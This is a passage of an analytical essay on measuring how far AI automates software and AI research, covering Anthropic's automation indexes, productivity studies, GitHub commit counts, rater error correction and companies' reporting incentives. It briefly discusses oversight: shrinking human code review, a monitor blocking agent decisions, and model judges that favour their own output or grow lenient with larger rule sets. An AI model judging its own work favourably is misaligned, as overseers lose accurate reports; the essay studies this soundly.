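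Redwood also criticises Anthropic's reasoning about cause. Anthropic argued that even if AI help had put Mythos Preview above the earlier trend, that help came from older models, so it would not implicate Mythos Preview. Redwood answers that if weaker models sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more. That seems right, though Redwood considers it a fairly minor point.

Later figures are inconclusive. In the autumn, staff using Anthropic's best internal model claimed a twelvefold uplift. Redwood's model implies that this would make progress almost three times as fast, but the measured rise on benchmarks was 1.9 times. The different periods may explain part of the gap, but the staff may also have overestimated their uplift, or labour may matter less than Redwood thinks.

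### A company that tried to double its output

Data from companies outside AI development show more clearly how activity translates into output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its technology chief announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

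The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Output by this measure had only about doubled, even though engineers had been told to raise it.

Some of the doubling would probably have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came as they used it more.

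The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than estimated. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither of which was clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it set no limits on spending for AI tools. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in under a year.

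There is little sign that engineers gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the added code.

Human review did not keep pace with the growth in pull requests. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The proportion of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would not capture slower damage to the codebase.

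Automated review may not remove the bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational and found that those who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up. This may be because the most overloaded teams adopted it first. Some companies have gone further. The software company StrongDM, for example, tells its agents that people must not review code.

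### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from the first line of code to the published release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Someone who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately, and going back a year reduces that problem.

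The gains shrink at every stage. Developers using autocomplete, agents they supervised live, and agents that worked alone changed 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work at each stage, such as checking changes and deciding what to ship. They fitted a model to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. With these estimates, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only about 1.6 times if human effort there stayed fixed. Agents did better than this because they also help with the later stages.

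An elasticity of 0.25 is well below the minimum that Kwa considers plausible. In his model, it would mean that Anthropic's staff code 270 times as fast and spend 1.5% of their time coding. But the two numbers are not directly comparable, because Kwa's σ is for a researcher who can move her time between coding and other work, while the GitHub estimate holds human effort at each stage fixed. The conflict also shrinks if much of the new code is padding. If the real increase in code is threefold instead of eightfold, an elasticity of 0.25 requires coding to be only about ten times as fast, and the uplift is still about 2.

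In the GitHub results, lines of code grew far more than commits, which gives some reason to suspect padding. The gap was much smaller at the company that He and colleagues studied, where lines per developer rose about 2.2 times and pull requests 1.8 times. That company is a closer comparison for Anthropic's eightfold figure than GitHub is, because the figure counts merged code at a company with review.

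The 30% estimate for releases leaves out any effect from agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. It also covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting AI. Among agents, the effect was 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for GitHub's and OpenAI's. Counting releases can also miss extra work, since a team that publishes every month may put twice as much into each release without publishing more often. The coding figures, on the other hand, may be too high because people tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy. By the same method, developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, showed a lasting 23% rise in commits.

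App store data provide a rough check on value. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or users may not have had time to find them.

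The two studies also differ on why the gains grow. The study by He and colleagues found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use, but couldn't separate this from the release of better models. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks levelled off for months, then jumped once Opus 4.5 came out. This suggests that better models contributed more than practice.

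### How far AI research resembles ordinary software

Much of the work at an AI company is ordinary software engineering, for which the comparison is fairly direct. Anthropic's code is also relatively new, which may increase the gains from AI. In the study by He and colleagues, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

Research differs from this in ways that could make the gains larger. A company can use a better training method in its next model without having to win customers in an app store. Researchers can also throw away the code for a failed experiment without anyone reviewing it. Some research tasks also have a score that an agent can check by itself. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025,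 and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these results as a speed-up of real training.

But other differences suggest that faster coding speeds up AI research less than it speeds up app development. Building a phone app takes almost no computing power, whereas a large experiment can occupy thousands of chips for days, no matter how quickly someone wrote the code. A subtle bug in a training run can waste all that computing time, so the most important code may need the slowest review. Someone also has to decide which experiments get the chips, and Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

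## Who and what the logs leave out

Usage logs leave out three things: work done without the model, such as a meeting where a research team decides which experiment gets the chips; people who use another company's model or none at all; and customers whose product or plan the developer did not sample. A survey can reach non-users and a developer can widen its sample, but usage logs will still miss discussions held in person.

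### Which accounts Anthropic counts

Anthropic's published series cover different customers and products.

| Series | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, Claude.ai | Individual accounts (Free and Pro plans in the August 2025 sample) | Company accounts |
| Economic Index, API | Traffic routed directly through Anthropic, much of it from Claude Code by February 2026 | Claude bought through another company's cloud |
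| Study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions | Interactive sessions | Agents that another program starts without a person |
| R&D Automation Index | Model development at Anthropic | Customers and rival AI companies |

The API data still included only direct traffic in the June 2026 edition. Many large firms buy Claude from a cloud provider they already have a contract with, such as Amazon or Google. The API data may therefore overrepresent start-ups and smaller software companies.

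In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey to learn what its logs could not show. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their usage data. But the survey reached only Claude users, and Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in the sampling period. Women made up 12% of the linked sample. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, a far larger share than in the US workforce.

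### Work that leaves no record

The same survey suggests that much of a job can be missing from a log. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic takes this to mean that managers use Claude for other things. If a research director spent all morning deciding which of two projects to drop, then ten minutes having Claude format a table, only the formatting would appear in the log.

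Usage logs leave out the hours people work without AI, which can make AI's share of the work look too large. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week in Claude Code, and Claude does 80% of the work in those sessions. If she does everything else without AI, Claude's share of her week's work is 20%.

Logs also rarely show whether anyone understood the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reviews the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own research and finds none that addresses how well staff understand it. The closest is how often people intervene in an agent's work, but that can include both an engineer who read the code and found a flaw and one who only pasted in an error message after the program crashed.

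Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. If he approves a change, his approval may look the same in the records as one from a colleague who spent an hour reading the code.

### Why ChatGPT and Claude look so different

In August 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations on Claude.ai. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), published by OpenAI, found that programming made up 4.2% of messages. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reported that programming rose above half of all tokens in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace developers use to call many companies' models. These figures can all be right because they measure different things.

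| Source | Coverage | Unit of count | Share of programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, August 2025 | Claude.ai Free and Pro accounts | Conversations | 36%, including other computing and mathematical tasks |
| *How People Use ChatGPT*, to mid-2025 | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro accounts | Messages | 4.2% |
| *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), January to September 2024 | US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot | Conversations, sorted by work activity | No headline share |
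| *State of AI*, 2025 | Requests sent through OpenRouter | Tokens | 11% early in the year, over 50% late in the year |

One reason is that the products have different users. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and more than 70% of their messages were unrelated to work. Programmers are a small part of that audience. But users sent about 18 billion messages a week, so the 4.2% about programming still amounts to roughly 750 million weekly messages.

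Companies also sell separate products to programmers, so data from their general chatbots underrepresent this group. The ChatGPT study leaves out the API, and OpenAI reports on Codex in other publications. Bing Copilot grew out of a search engine, and the sample of its conversations excludes GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's product for programmers. OpenRouter's data overrepresent programmers, since most of its customers are developers.

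The unit used to measure usage matters as much as the audience. In a hypothetical service with 100 conversations, 10 are about programming. Each of these has 12 messages and uses 60,000 tokens, because the model has to read a lot of code. Each of the other 90 has 4 messages and uses 2,000 tokens. Programming then makes up 10% of conversations, 25% of messages and 77% of tokens. Coding agents raise the token share further because they resend much of the same code to the model at each step.

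These figures therefore do not show that Claude's users program nine times as much as ChatGPT's. A trend within one source is more informative, but only if that source's users and products stay similar.

### When the mix of users changes

Suppose 60% of a sample comes from professionals, who delegate 70% of their conversations, and 40% from casual users, who delegate 30%. The overall automation share is 54% (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30). A year later, professionals delegate 75% and casual users 35%, but so many casual users have signed up that professionals account for only 30% of the sample. The overall share is now 47% (0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 35).

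Both groups delegate more, but the total has fallen by 7 points because the mix of the two groups has changed. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the mix had stayed the same, the total would have risen by 5 points to 59%, so the change in mix lowered it by 12 points.

The mix of tasks on Claude.ai shifted as casual users arrived and coding moved to the API. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average US wage for the tasks people brought to the site fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. Anthropic attributes the drop mostly to an increase in simple factual questions and a decrease in coding.

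It is hard to tell how much coding left the logs. Anthropic reported an 18% fall in computing and mathematical tasks, but the published shares are 36% for August 2025 and 35% for February 2026. An 18% fall from 36% would leave about 30%. Anthropic may have relabeled the older conversations or weighted them differently.

Even the larger fall in coding's share would probably not have changed the automation share much. If coding conversations were 20 points more automated than the rest, a 6.5-point fall in coding would lower the overall automation share by 1.3 points. That could account for the published change between November and February, when augmentation rose from 52% to 53%, but it is too small to hide a large shift in behaviour. The effect would be bigger if the programmers who left had delegated the most.

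The earlier rise in delegation is harder to explain by a change in the mix of tasks. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that directive conversations grew from 27% of the Claude.ai sample in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. The increase occurred across a wide range of occupational categories, so it did not come only from people bringing Claude different tasks. But new users may delegate more than existing users even on the same tasks, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the user base could have contributed.

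When work moves from chat to agents, the automation share can fall in both the chat data and the API data, even if people delegate as much as before. Suppose 50 of 100 chats and 77 of 100 API calls count as automation. Then 20 of the chats, including 13 that count as automation, move to Claude Code, and each becomes one API call. The share in chat falls from 50% to 46% (37 of 80), and the share on the API falls from 77% to 75% (90 of 120).

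This may partly explain the rise in augmentation that Anthropic found on both platforms in February 2026. The effect on the API would be larger than in the example, because Claude Code splits one job into many calls.

Anthropic could largely remove these effects by following a fixed group of customers across all its products. Anthropic's June 2026 comparison of autonomy in Claude Code and chat used a related method, but only for a single period. Applying that method over time would separate changes in what people do from changes in how they do it.

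### Research inside the leading AI companies

Customer data do not cover the companies building the most capable models, which is the most important gap for studying research automation. Researchers at OpenAI and Google mostly use their own employers' models, so they hardly appear in Anthropic's customer logs. The AI researchers who do appear may be students, academics or staff at smaller companies, who have far fewer chips and work on different problems. Better classifiers would not fix this, because they can only classify records that are in the logs.

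Anthropic's internal index covers only Anthropic. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, but companies with similar shares can work very differently. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a list of steps in AI adoption. He puts Anthropic at the third step, where people step in only when something goes wrong; at the fourth, Claude itself starts most of the agents. Another company could have AI write just as much code and still have an engineer read every line.

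Other differences could matter too. Google's codebase is much older than Anthropic's, and the company that He and colleagues studied gained less from AI in its older code. Google and Anthropic also have different internal models, amounts of computing power and rules about what agents may do.

Readers can infer little about the industry from one company's figure. Suppose Anthropic does a fifth of all frontier AI research and Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research. AI would then lead about 9% of research across the industry if it leads 5% of the research elsewhere, or about 37% if it leads 40% elsewhere.

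Bodkin and colleagues examined public AI research and development code from 224 organisations and found traces of AI use in about 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026, far below the 75% that the three companies report. Some of the difference is probably real, since the companies have better models and spend more on using them. But the 17% is a minimum, because AI use often leaves no trace in public code.

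### Counting commits on GitHub

The Next Web reported in June 2026, without giving a source, that Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of public commits on GitHub. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* credits the count to the developer Paul Kinlan (2026). The figure dates from the week of 16 March, when Claude Code accounted for 2.6 million of 57.8 million public commits. In late September 2025, its share was about 0.7%, or 180,000 of 27.7 million.

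The Next Web also reports that GitHub was handling 275 million commits a week. The 2.6 million figure is about 1% of that total, which presumably includes private code. If it does, public commits are only about a fifth of all commits, and Claude Code's share of the private ones is unknown.

Kinlan's script searches for commit messages that credit an agent as co-author and for commits from agents' own accounts. Searching for accounts alone can miss most of an agent's commits. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 Claude Code commits in a late-2025 snapshot of more than 180 million code repositories. Searching only for Claude's account would have found 3.3% of them.

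Even the combined search misses commits without a signature. Users can switch the signature off in Claude Code's settings, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Much?*. Some products rarely leave a signature. Khosravani and Mockus found configuration files for GitHub Copilot in 92,276 projects, but signs of it in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

Counting commits also favours some agents over others. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits, although Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in a dataset they used for comparison. Claude Code had more commits but only 5,137 pull requests. Codex's work usually reaches a project through a pull request, and the project often combines all the commits in it into one, which erases the agent's signature. This is probably why Conffab's estimate for all AI tools together, roughly 5% of public commits, is barely higher than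 the share for Claude Code alone.

The method of counting can change what an agent seems to do. Khosravani and Mockus looked at Devin, which contributes code through both pull requests and commits. New features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but only 21% of its commits.

A few projects or people who use AI heavily can also skew the results. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) found signs of AI in 8.4% of 23,237 pull requests. The figure falls to 7.0% without one project, ClickHouse, where 69% of sampled pull requests had such signs. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) describes a project where half of the commits in 2026 disclosed AI use. One maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

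In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces of coding agents in 72% of projects created after August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. Many of the new projects are about AI agents. GitHub's overall AI share can therefore rise as new projects appear, even if established projects use AI no more than before.

More recent data point to further growth, though not on a comparable scale. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, found a public sign of an agent in 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent pull requests on GitHub as of 1 December 2026. The sampling error is about 2 percentage points, but the newest pull requests may come disproportionately from countries where it is working hours.

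These counts are good evidence that agents spread quickly after early 2025, because several methods show it and none relies on an AI company's own logs, but they don't reliably show how much AI is used.

### Detecting AI-written code without a signature

Another approach is to examine the code itself. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). Their human-written examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. They had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. The classifier thus learned from pairs of functions that did similar things, one written by a person and the other by AI.

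Daniotti and colleagues applied a classifier that detects AI-written code to 31 million functions. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US developers contributed to GitHub in December 2024, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. In a test pair of one AI-written and one human-written function, the classifier would give the AI-written one the higher score about 96% of the time. The estimate for China leaves out code on Gitee, a different site that many Chinese programmers use.

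This was before Claude Code came out, when most AI help with code came from autocomplete and chat windows. These leave no signature, so a search for signatures would have missed most of that help. The estimate was also close to what Microsoft and Google were then claiming for their own code. That makes their claims more believable but does not confirm them, since the study covered only public code.

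The classifier may miss code from newer models if it looks less like the training examples, and it may flag human code if people who work with AI all day start to write like AI. The estimate covers Python, the main language of AI research, but most Python programmers are not AI researchers. As with signatures, the results depend on who is in the sample. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, and the most experienced developers used it for 28%.

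### Asking firms

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they use AI. Unlike developers' logs, the survey includes businesses that use no AI. The share using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, so most American firms were still absent from every AI company's logs at that point.

The Census figures also depend on how the survey defines AI use. Until late 2025, it asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the share of firms reporting AI use jumped to more than one in six. A reader who missed the new wording could mistake the jump for a sudden rise in adoption.

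A more basic limitation for AI research is that the survey records one yes-or-no answer per firm, so a firm where one employee uses AI to draft adverts counts the same as one where agents write most of the code. The leading AI companies would all answer "yes", adding only a handful of answers to the total.

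## How the figures can err or be steered

Suppose an AI company carried out 1,000 research tasks last month and AI led 100 of them, so the true share at AL4 is 10%. The company has a language model rate every task. The model correctly labels 90% of the AL4 tasks, which gives 90, but it also mislabels 15% of the other 900 tasks as AL4, which adds 135. The company therefore reports 225 tasks, or 22.5%, which is more than twice the true share, even though nobody tried to mislead anyone.

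The errors inflate the share because AI led so few of the tasks that there are many more chances to credit it wrongly than to miss its work. With the same error rates, the reported share would be correct if the true share were 60% and too low if it were higher. At a true share of 80%, the company would report 75%.

### Correcting for the rater's errors

A company that knows how often its rater errs in each direction can work backwards to the true share:

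True share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of AL4 tasks that the rater labels AL4, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of all other tasks that it labels AL4, here 15%. The formula gives (22.5 − 15) / (90 − 15), which is 10%.

To estimate the two rates, the company needs a sample of tasks that people have rated without seeing the model's labels. Overall accuracy is not enough, because another rater with the same 85.5% accuracy as the one in the example would report the correct 10% if it missed as many AL4 tasks as it wrongly added.

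The sample also has to be large. If the company checks 200 tasks that AI did not lead and finds that the rater mislabeled 30, the false-positive rate is probably between 10% and 20%. The formula then puts the true share anywhere from 4% to 16%, even if the detection rate is known exactly.

Validation data can also go out of date, because the false-positive rate depends on the mix of work. Suppose a rater mistakes 10% of AL3 tasks for AL4 and makes almost no mistakes on lower levels. The false-positive rate is about 0.5% when AL3 tasks make up 5% of the work below AL4, but rises to about 9% when they make up 90%. The very low AL4 share that Anthropic found in February 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a higher false-positive rate in August, when most of the work below AL4 had reached AL3.

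People also disagree about the right label. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations based on five sets of human ratings, on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. The usual three to five raters per example were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if researchers divided them well, using many examples with a few raters each to find the majority label, or fewer examples with more raters to measure disagreement.

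An automation index needs both the engineers' majority labels and a measure of how much the engineers disagree. The majority labels are used to calculate the error rates for the formula, and the level of disagreement shows whether engineers share an idea of what "leads" means. If they split evenly on a task, there is no correct label to compare with the model's.

According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic advised developers in November 2026 to validate the AI graders used in safety evaluations against human experts and to report statistical uncertainty. The same advice applies to an index that relies on an AI grader.

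### Do model raters favour AI's work?

Language models sometimes judge their own output too favourably. To avoid this bias, *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) used fixed rules rather than a model to score four models' answers to 263 workplace tasks. The rules rewarded features such as length, structure and words that signal reasoning. The models averaged 61.0 points out of 100 on hard tasks and 53.2 on easy ones. Jadhav and Danve attribute the higher scores on hard tasks to longer answers, so the rules introduced a bias of their own towards length.

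An AI judge that prefers its own output picks its own answer over a better one. This bias would affect the rater for Anthropic's index less directly, because it uses work records to rate how much of a task AI did and doesn't choose between answers.

An index built from records could still give AI too much credit. Suppose an engineer spends a morning working out why a training run failed, posts "found it, bad data file" on Slack, and asks Claude for a fix. Claude makes the fix and writes a two-page summary of the problem. A rater that likes Claude's prose may credit Claude with the diagnosis, but an impartial rater might too, because the records contain much more about Claude's part. Chan and colleagues count AI systems' extensive logs as an advantage for oversight, since they make AI's work easier to audit than a person's, but the same logs could tilt the index towards AI.

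Anthropic could separate these explanations by having someone rewrite a sample of records so that human and AI contributions are equally long and polished, then rating the sample again. If the AL4 share fell, style or length had affected the original ratings. Having another company's model rate the same records would help show whether Claude favours Claude in particular.

Model judges can also be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chatbot responses broke certain rules. One response encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged it for breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when checking that rule alone, but reported no violation when checking the response against the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec,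 which contains the rule.

Every judge model that Liao and colleagues tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew. In nearly all the inconsistencies, the judges were more lenient with the larger set. Clearer rules and further training helped, but prompting the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

Choosing an Automation Level is a different task from looking for violations, so these results don't show whether an index would be too high or too low, but they do give a reason to test how the question affects the answer. A rater choosing among six levels may treat a borderline task differently from a rater deciding only whether AI led the task. Anthropic could ask its rater both questions about the same tasks and compare the AL4 shares.

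### When the rating model changes

A rater with constant error rates distorts a trend less than a single figure. With the error rates from the first example, a true rise from 10% to 30% would appear as a rise from 22.5% to 37.5%. The reported increase would be 15 points instead of 20, but the direction would be right.

Replacing the rater can produce a false trend. Suppose AI leads 30% of tasks (AL4) in both spring and autumn. The spring rater detects 80% of AL4 tasks and mislabels 5% of other tasks as AL4, so the company reports 27.5%. The autumn rater detects 95% and mislabels 10%, so the company reports 35.5%, an 8-point rise caused entirely by the change of rater.

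This matters for the Economic Index because Anthropic names a newer Claude model for most releases, although its list of releases doesn't specify whether those models also labelled the conversations.

When a developer changes raters, it can have the old and new raters label the same batch of old records and publish both results. In the example, the autumn rater would give 35.5% for the spring records too, so readers would know that the rise came from the change of rater. The same check works when a developer keeps the model but rewrites its instructions. Keeping the old rater forever would not solve the problem, because a model from 2024 might misread the records of a 2026 coding agent, and developers eventually retire their models.

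### Choosing what to count

Two figures from the Economic Index seem to contradict each other. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported in 2025 that nearly 80% of business interactions with Claude were automated. Jadhav and Danve reported in 2026 that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation.

The first figure covers only business customers on the API, which explains part of the contrast. But two analysts can reach very different shares even from identical records. Consider a service with 100 records, each a chat conversation or an API call:

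| Task | Records | Automated records | Tokens per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining an idea | 60 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Drafting a letter | 30 | 12 | 2,000 |
| Fixing code | 10 | 9 | 50,000 |

The automation share is 27% if the analyst counts records, 47% if the analyst averages the shares of the three tasks, and 77% if the analyst counts tokens, because fixing code uses so much text. If the ten code records are all calls from one coding-agent session, and the analyst counts that session as one automated record, the share by record falls to 21%. Each of these is a reasonable measure, but they measure different things. Counting records, for instance, measures how often people delegate, while averaging over tasks measures how far delegation has spread across kinds of work.

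The 78.7% figure depends more on the definition of automation than on weighting. Anthropic counts both directive use and feedback loops as automation, as does Poleg in his chart of the index in *AI at Work*. Jadhav and Danve count only directive use (21.3%) as automation and put feedback loops (32.5%) under augmentation. With Anthropic's grouping, their numbers would give 53.8% automation.

Jadhav and Danve's description of feedback loops as people refining AI's output would justify their grouping, but it is closer to Anthropic's definition of task iteration. In a feedback loop, users mainly report results. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Axios in 2025 that the distinctions between delegating and going back and forth were "subtle and emerging right now". Even so, Jadhav and Danve are wrong to attribute a ratio of about 4:1 in favour of augmentation to Anthropic's original analysis,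 which found a split of 57% to 43%, or about 1.3:1.

They do not state how they weighted the 3,364 tasks in their analysis. A copy of the index's task-level data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, gives the share of each mode within a task but not the number of conversations. Someone using this file alone would have to give every task equal weight. Appel and colleagues found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025. If all 3,364 tasks had equal weight, those ten would count for 0.3% of the average.

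Equal weighting is therefore the most likely method, but it doesn't fit perfectly. No task in the file has a feedback-loop share above 67%, and the first few tasks listed have none, so an average of 32.5% would be surprisingly high.

The weighting can't explain most of the gap. Directive use made up 27% of Claude.ai conversations in late 2024. Counting everything else as augmentation would have raised the index's original 57% to 73% with the same weighting. This leaves about 6 points of the gap for the weighting, the sample and any errors to explain. The data may also have been old. Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025) includes a task-level file in its March 2025 release, so a paper from April 2026 may describe how people used Claude when Claude Code was only weeks old.

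The automation share also depends on which conversations are included in the total. In a copy of the index data on the site Baselight, the share is a percentage of only the conversations that the classifier could place in a mode. For Claude.ai in November 2025, leaving out the 3% that fell in neither group would raise automation from 45% to about 46%. If the classifier could not place a fifth of conversations, leaving those out could raise automation from 40% to 50%.

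A percentage and a count from the same records can give very different impressions. Business Today reports that Anthropic's online monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions by the company's research and engineering agents in August 2026. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions in a month, though the rate, roughly one in 47,000, sounds negligible.

### Reasons to report high or low

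A high automation figure can help a company sell its coding agent or its shares. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published much of its research data. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi notes that the company has filed an S-1, the document US companies submit to regulators before a public offering. Investors may see a model that does a quarter of Anthropic's own research as a valuable product.

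The same figure can support a call for regulation. The Next Web reports that the June 2026 essay with the 80% code figure also called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier AI development. Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index in September, the same month Amodei urged the industry to slow down. That timing is consistent with both a sincere wish to warn people and a wish to impress investors.

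High figures also attract criticism. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has listed actions that make him question what Anthropic stands for. His list, which thezvi reproduces, includes Claude's 26% share of AI development alongside deals for $500 billion of computing power.

A low figure can keep a company below a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage its models' risks, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it. If crossing a threshold brings extra duties or awkward questions, a company has a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible estimates.

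The strength of this reason depends on the duties. Calvin complains that the current policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. If he is right, crossing the threshold burdens Anthropic less than it would have under the old policy, so the company has less to gain from a low estimate.

These incentives are not evidence of misconduct. Anthropic has published figures that are awkward for it, and it warned readers that its eightfold rise in code per engineer overstates the productivity gain.

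A company can mislead with accurate figures by choosing which ones to emphasise. In August 2026, AI did none of Anthropic's research at AL5, 26% at AL4 and more than 90% at AL3 or above. A company could reassure the public by leading with the first figure or alarm it by leading with the last. METR criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report for a related omission, overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

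Selective publication can create a false trend even if no one falsifies the data. Suppose a company tracks ten measures of AI use, none of which has really changed. Each measured change is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the company publishes only the largest increase, it will report a rise of about 4.6 points on average.

The choice of models can also affect the estimate. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in a system card that its models were improving at about 1.7 times the earlier rate, while METR, which included newer internal models, estimated about 1.9 times. Including those models is reasonable for measuring how fast the company's research is moving, but a reader who didn't know about the difference might think progress had sped up between the two estimates.

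Some gaps in what developers publish have good explanations. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Other gaps are harder to assess. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's June essay has no breakdown of how much recent progress came from AI's help and how much from computing power, data and human-led research. That breakdown would matter most for Anthropic's argument, though the company may not have been able to separate these contributions.

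A series can also end for innocent reasons. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index left the overall split out of its main text, but changes to the sample would have made the old comparison misleading anyway. Still, readers lost the longest-running measure of delegation while people were moving to agents. Publishing the old and new measures side by side for one edition would have helped, as would announcing in advance which figures will appear and when.

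CSET says the evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Companies would then get much less publicity from a high figure. But they could have a stronger incentive to report low figures if governments used the reports to decide which rules apply to each company.

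### Targets and token counts

Staff and customers can distort usage data without thinking about the AI developer. Suppose a company starts ranking its 100 engineers by how many tokens they use. Before the ranking, each used a million tokens a week, 60% of them on delegated tasks. Ten engineers now compete for the top spot, and each uses another ten million a week on delegated tasks. They have agents reread the whole codebase before every small fix, or run five agents on one problem and throw away four of the answers. The company's total use doubles and the delegated share rises from 60% to 80%, although the other 90 engineers have changed nothing.

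If ten engineers use an AI model only to impress their manager, their sessions still enter the AI developer's logs and raise the usage figures. Counting people instead of tokens would limit this effect, since each engineer would count once.

A target for finished work is harder to game, but even people who meet it honestly may do so at the expense of something it doesn't measure. The software company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests got its increase with little sign of gaming, but human review didn't keep up.

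What staff at an AI company write about their work can also affect the figures. A team whose manager praises automation may post "Claude did this" after steering Claude for hours, while a team worried about its jobs may emphasise its own part. Anthropic's index relies partly on Slack messages, so either habit could change the ratings even if the work stayed the same.

### Usage shares and benchmark scores

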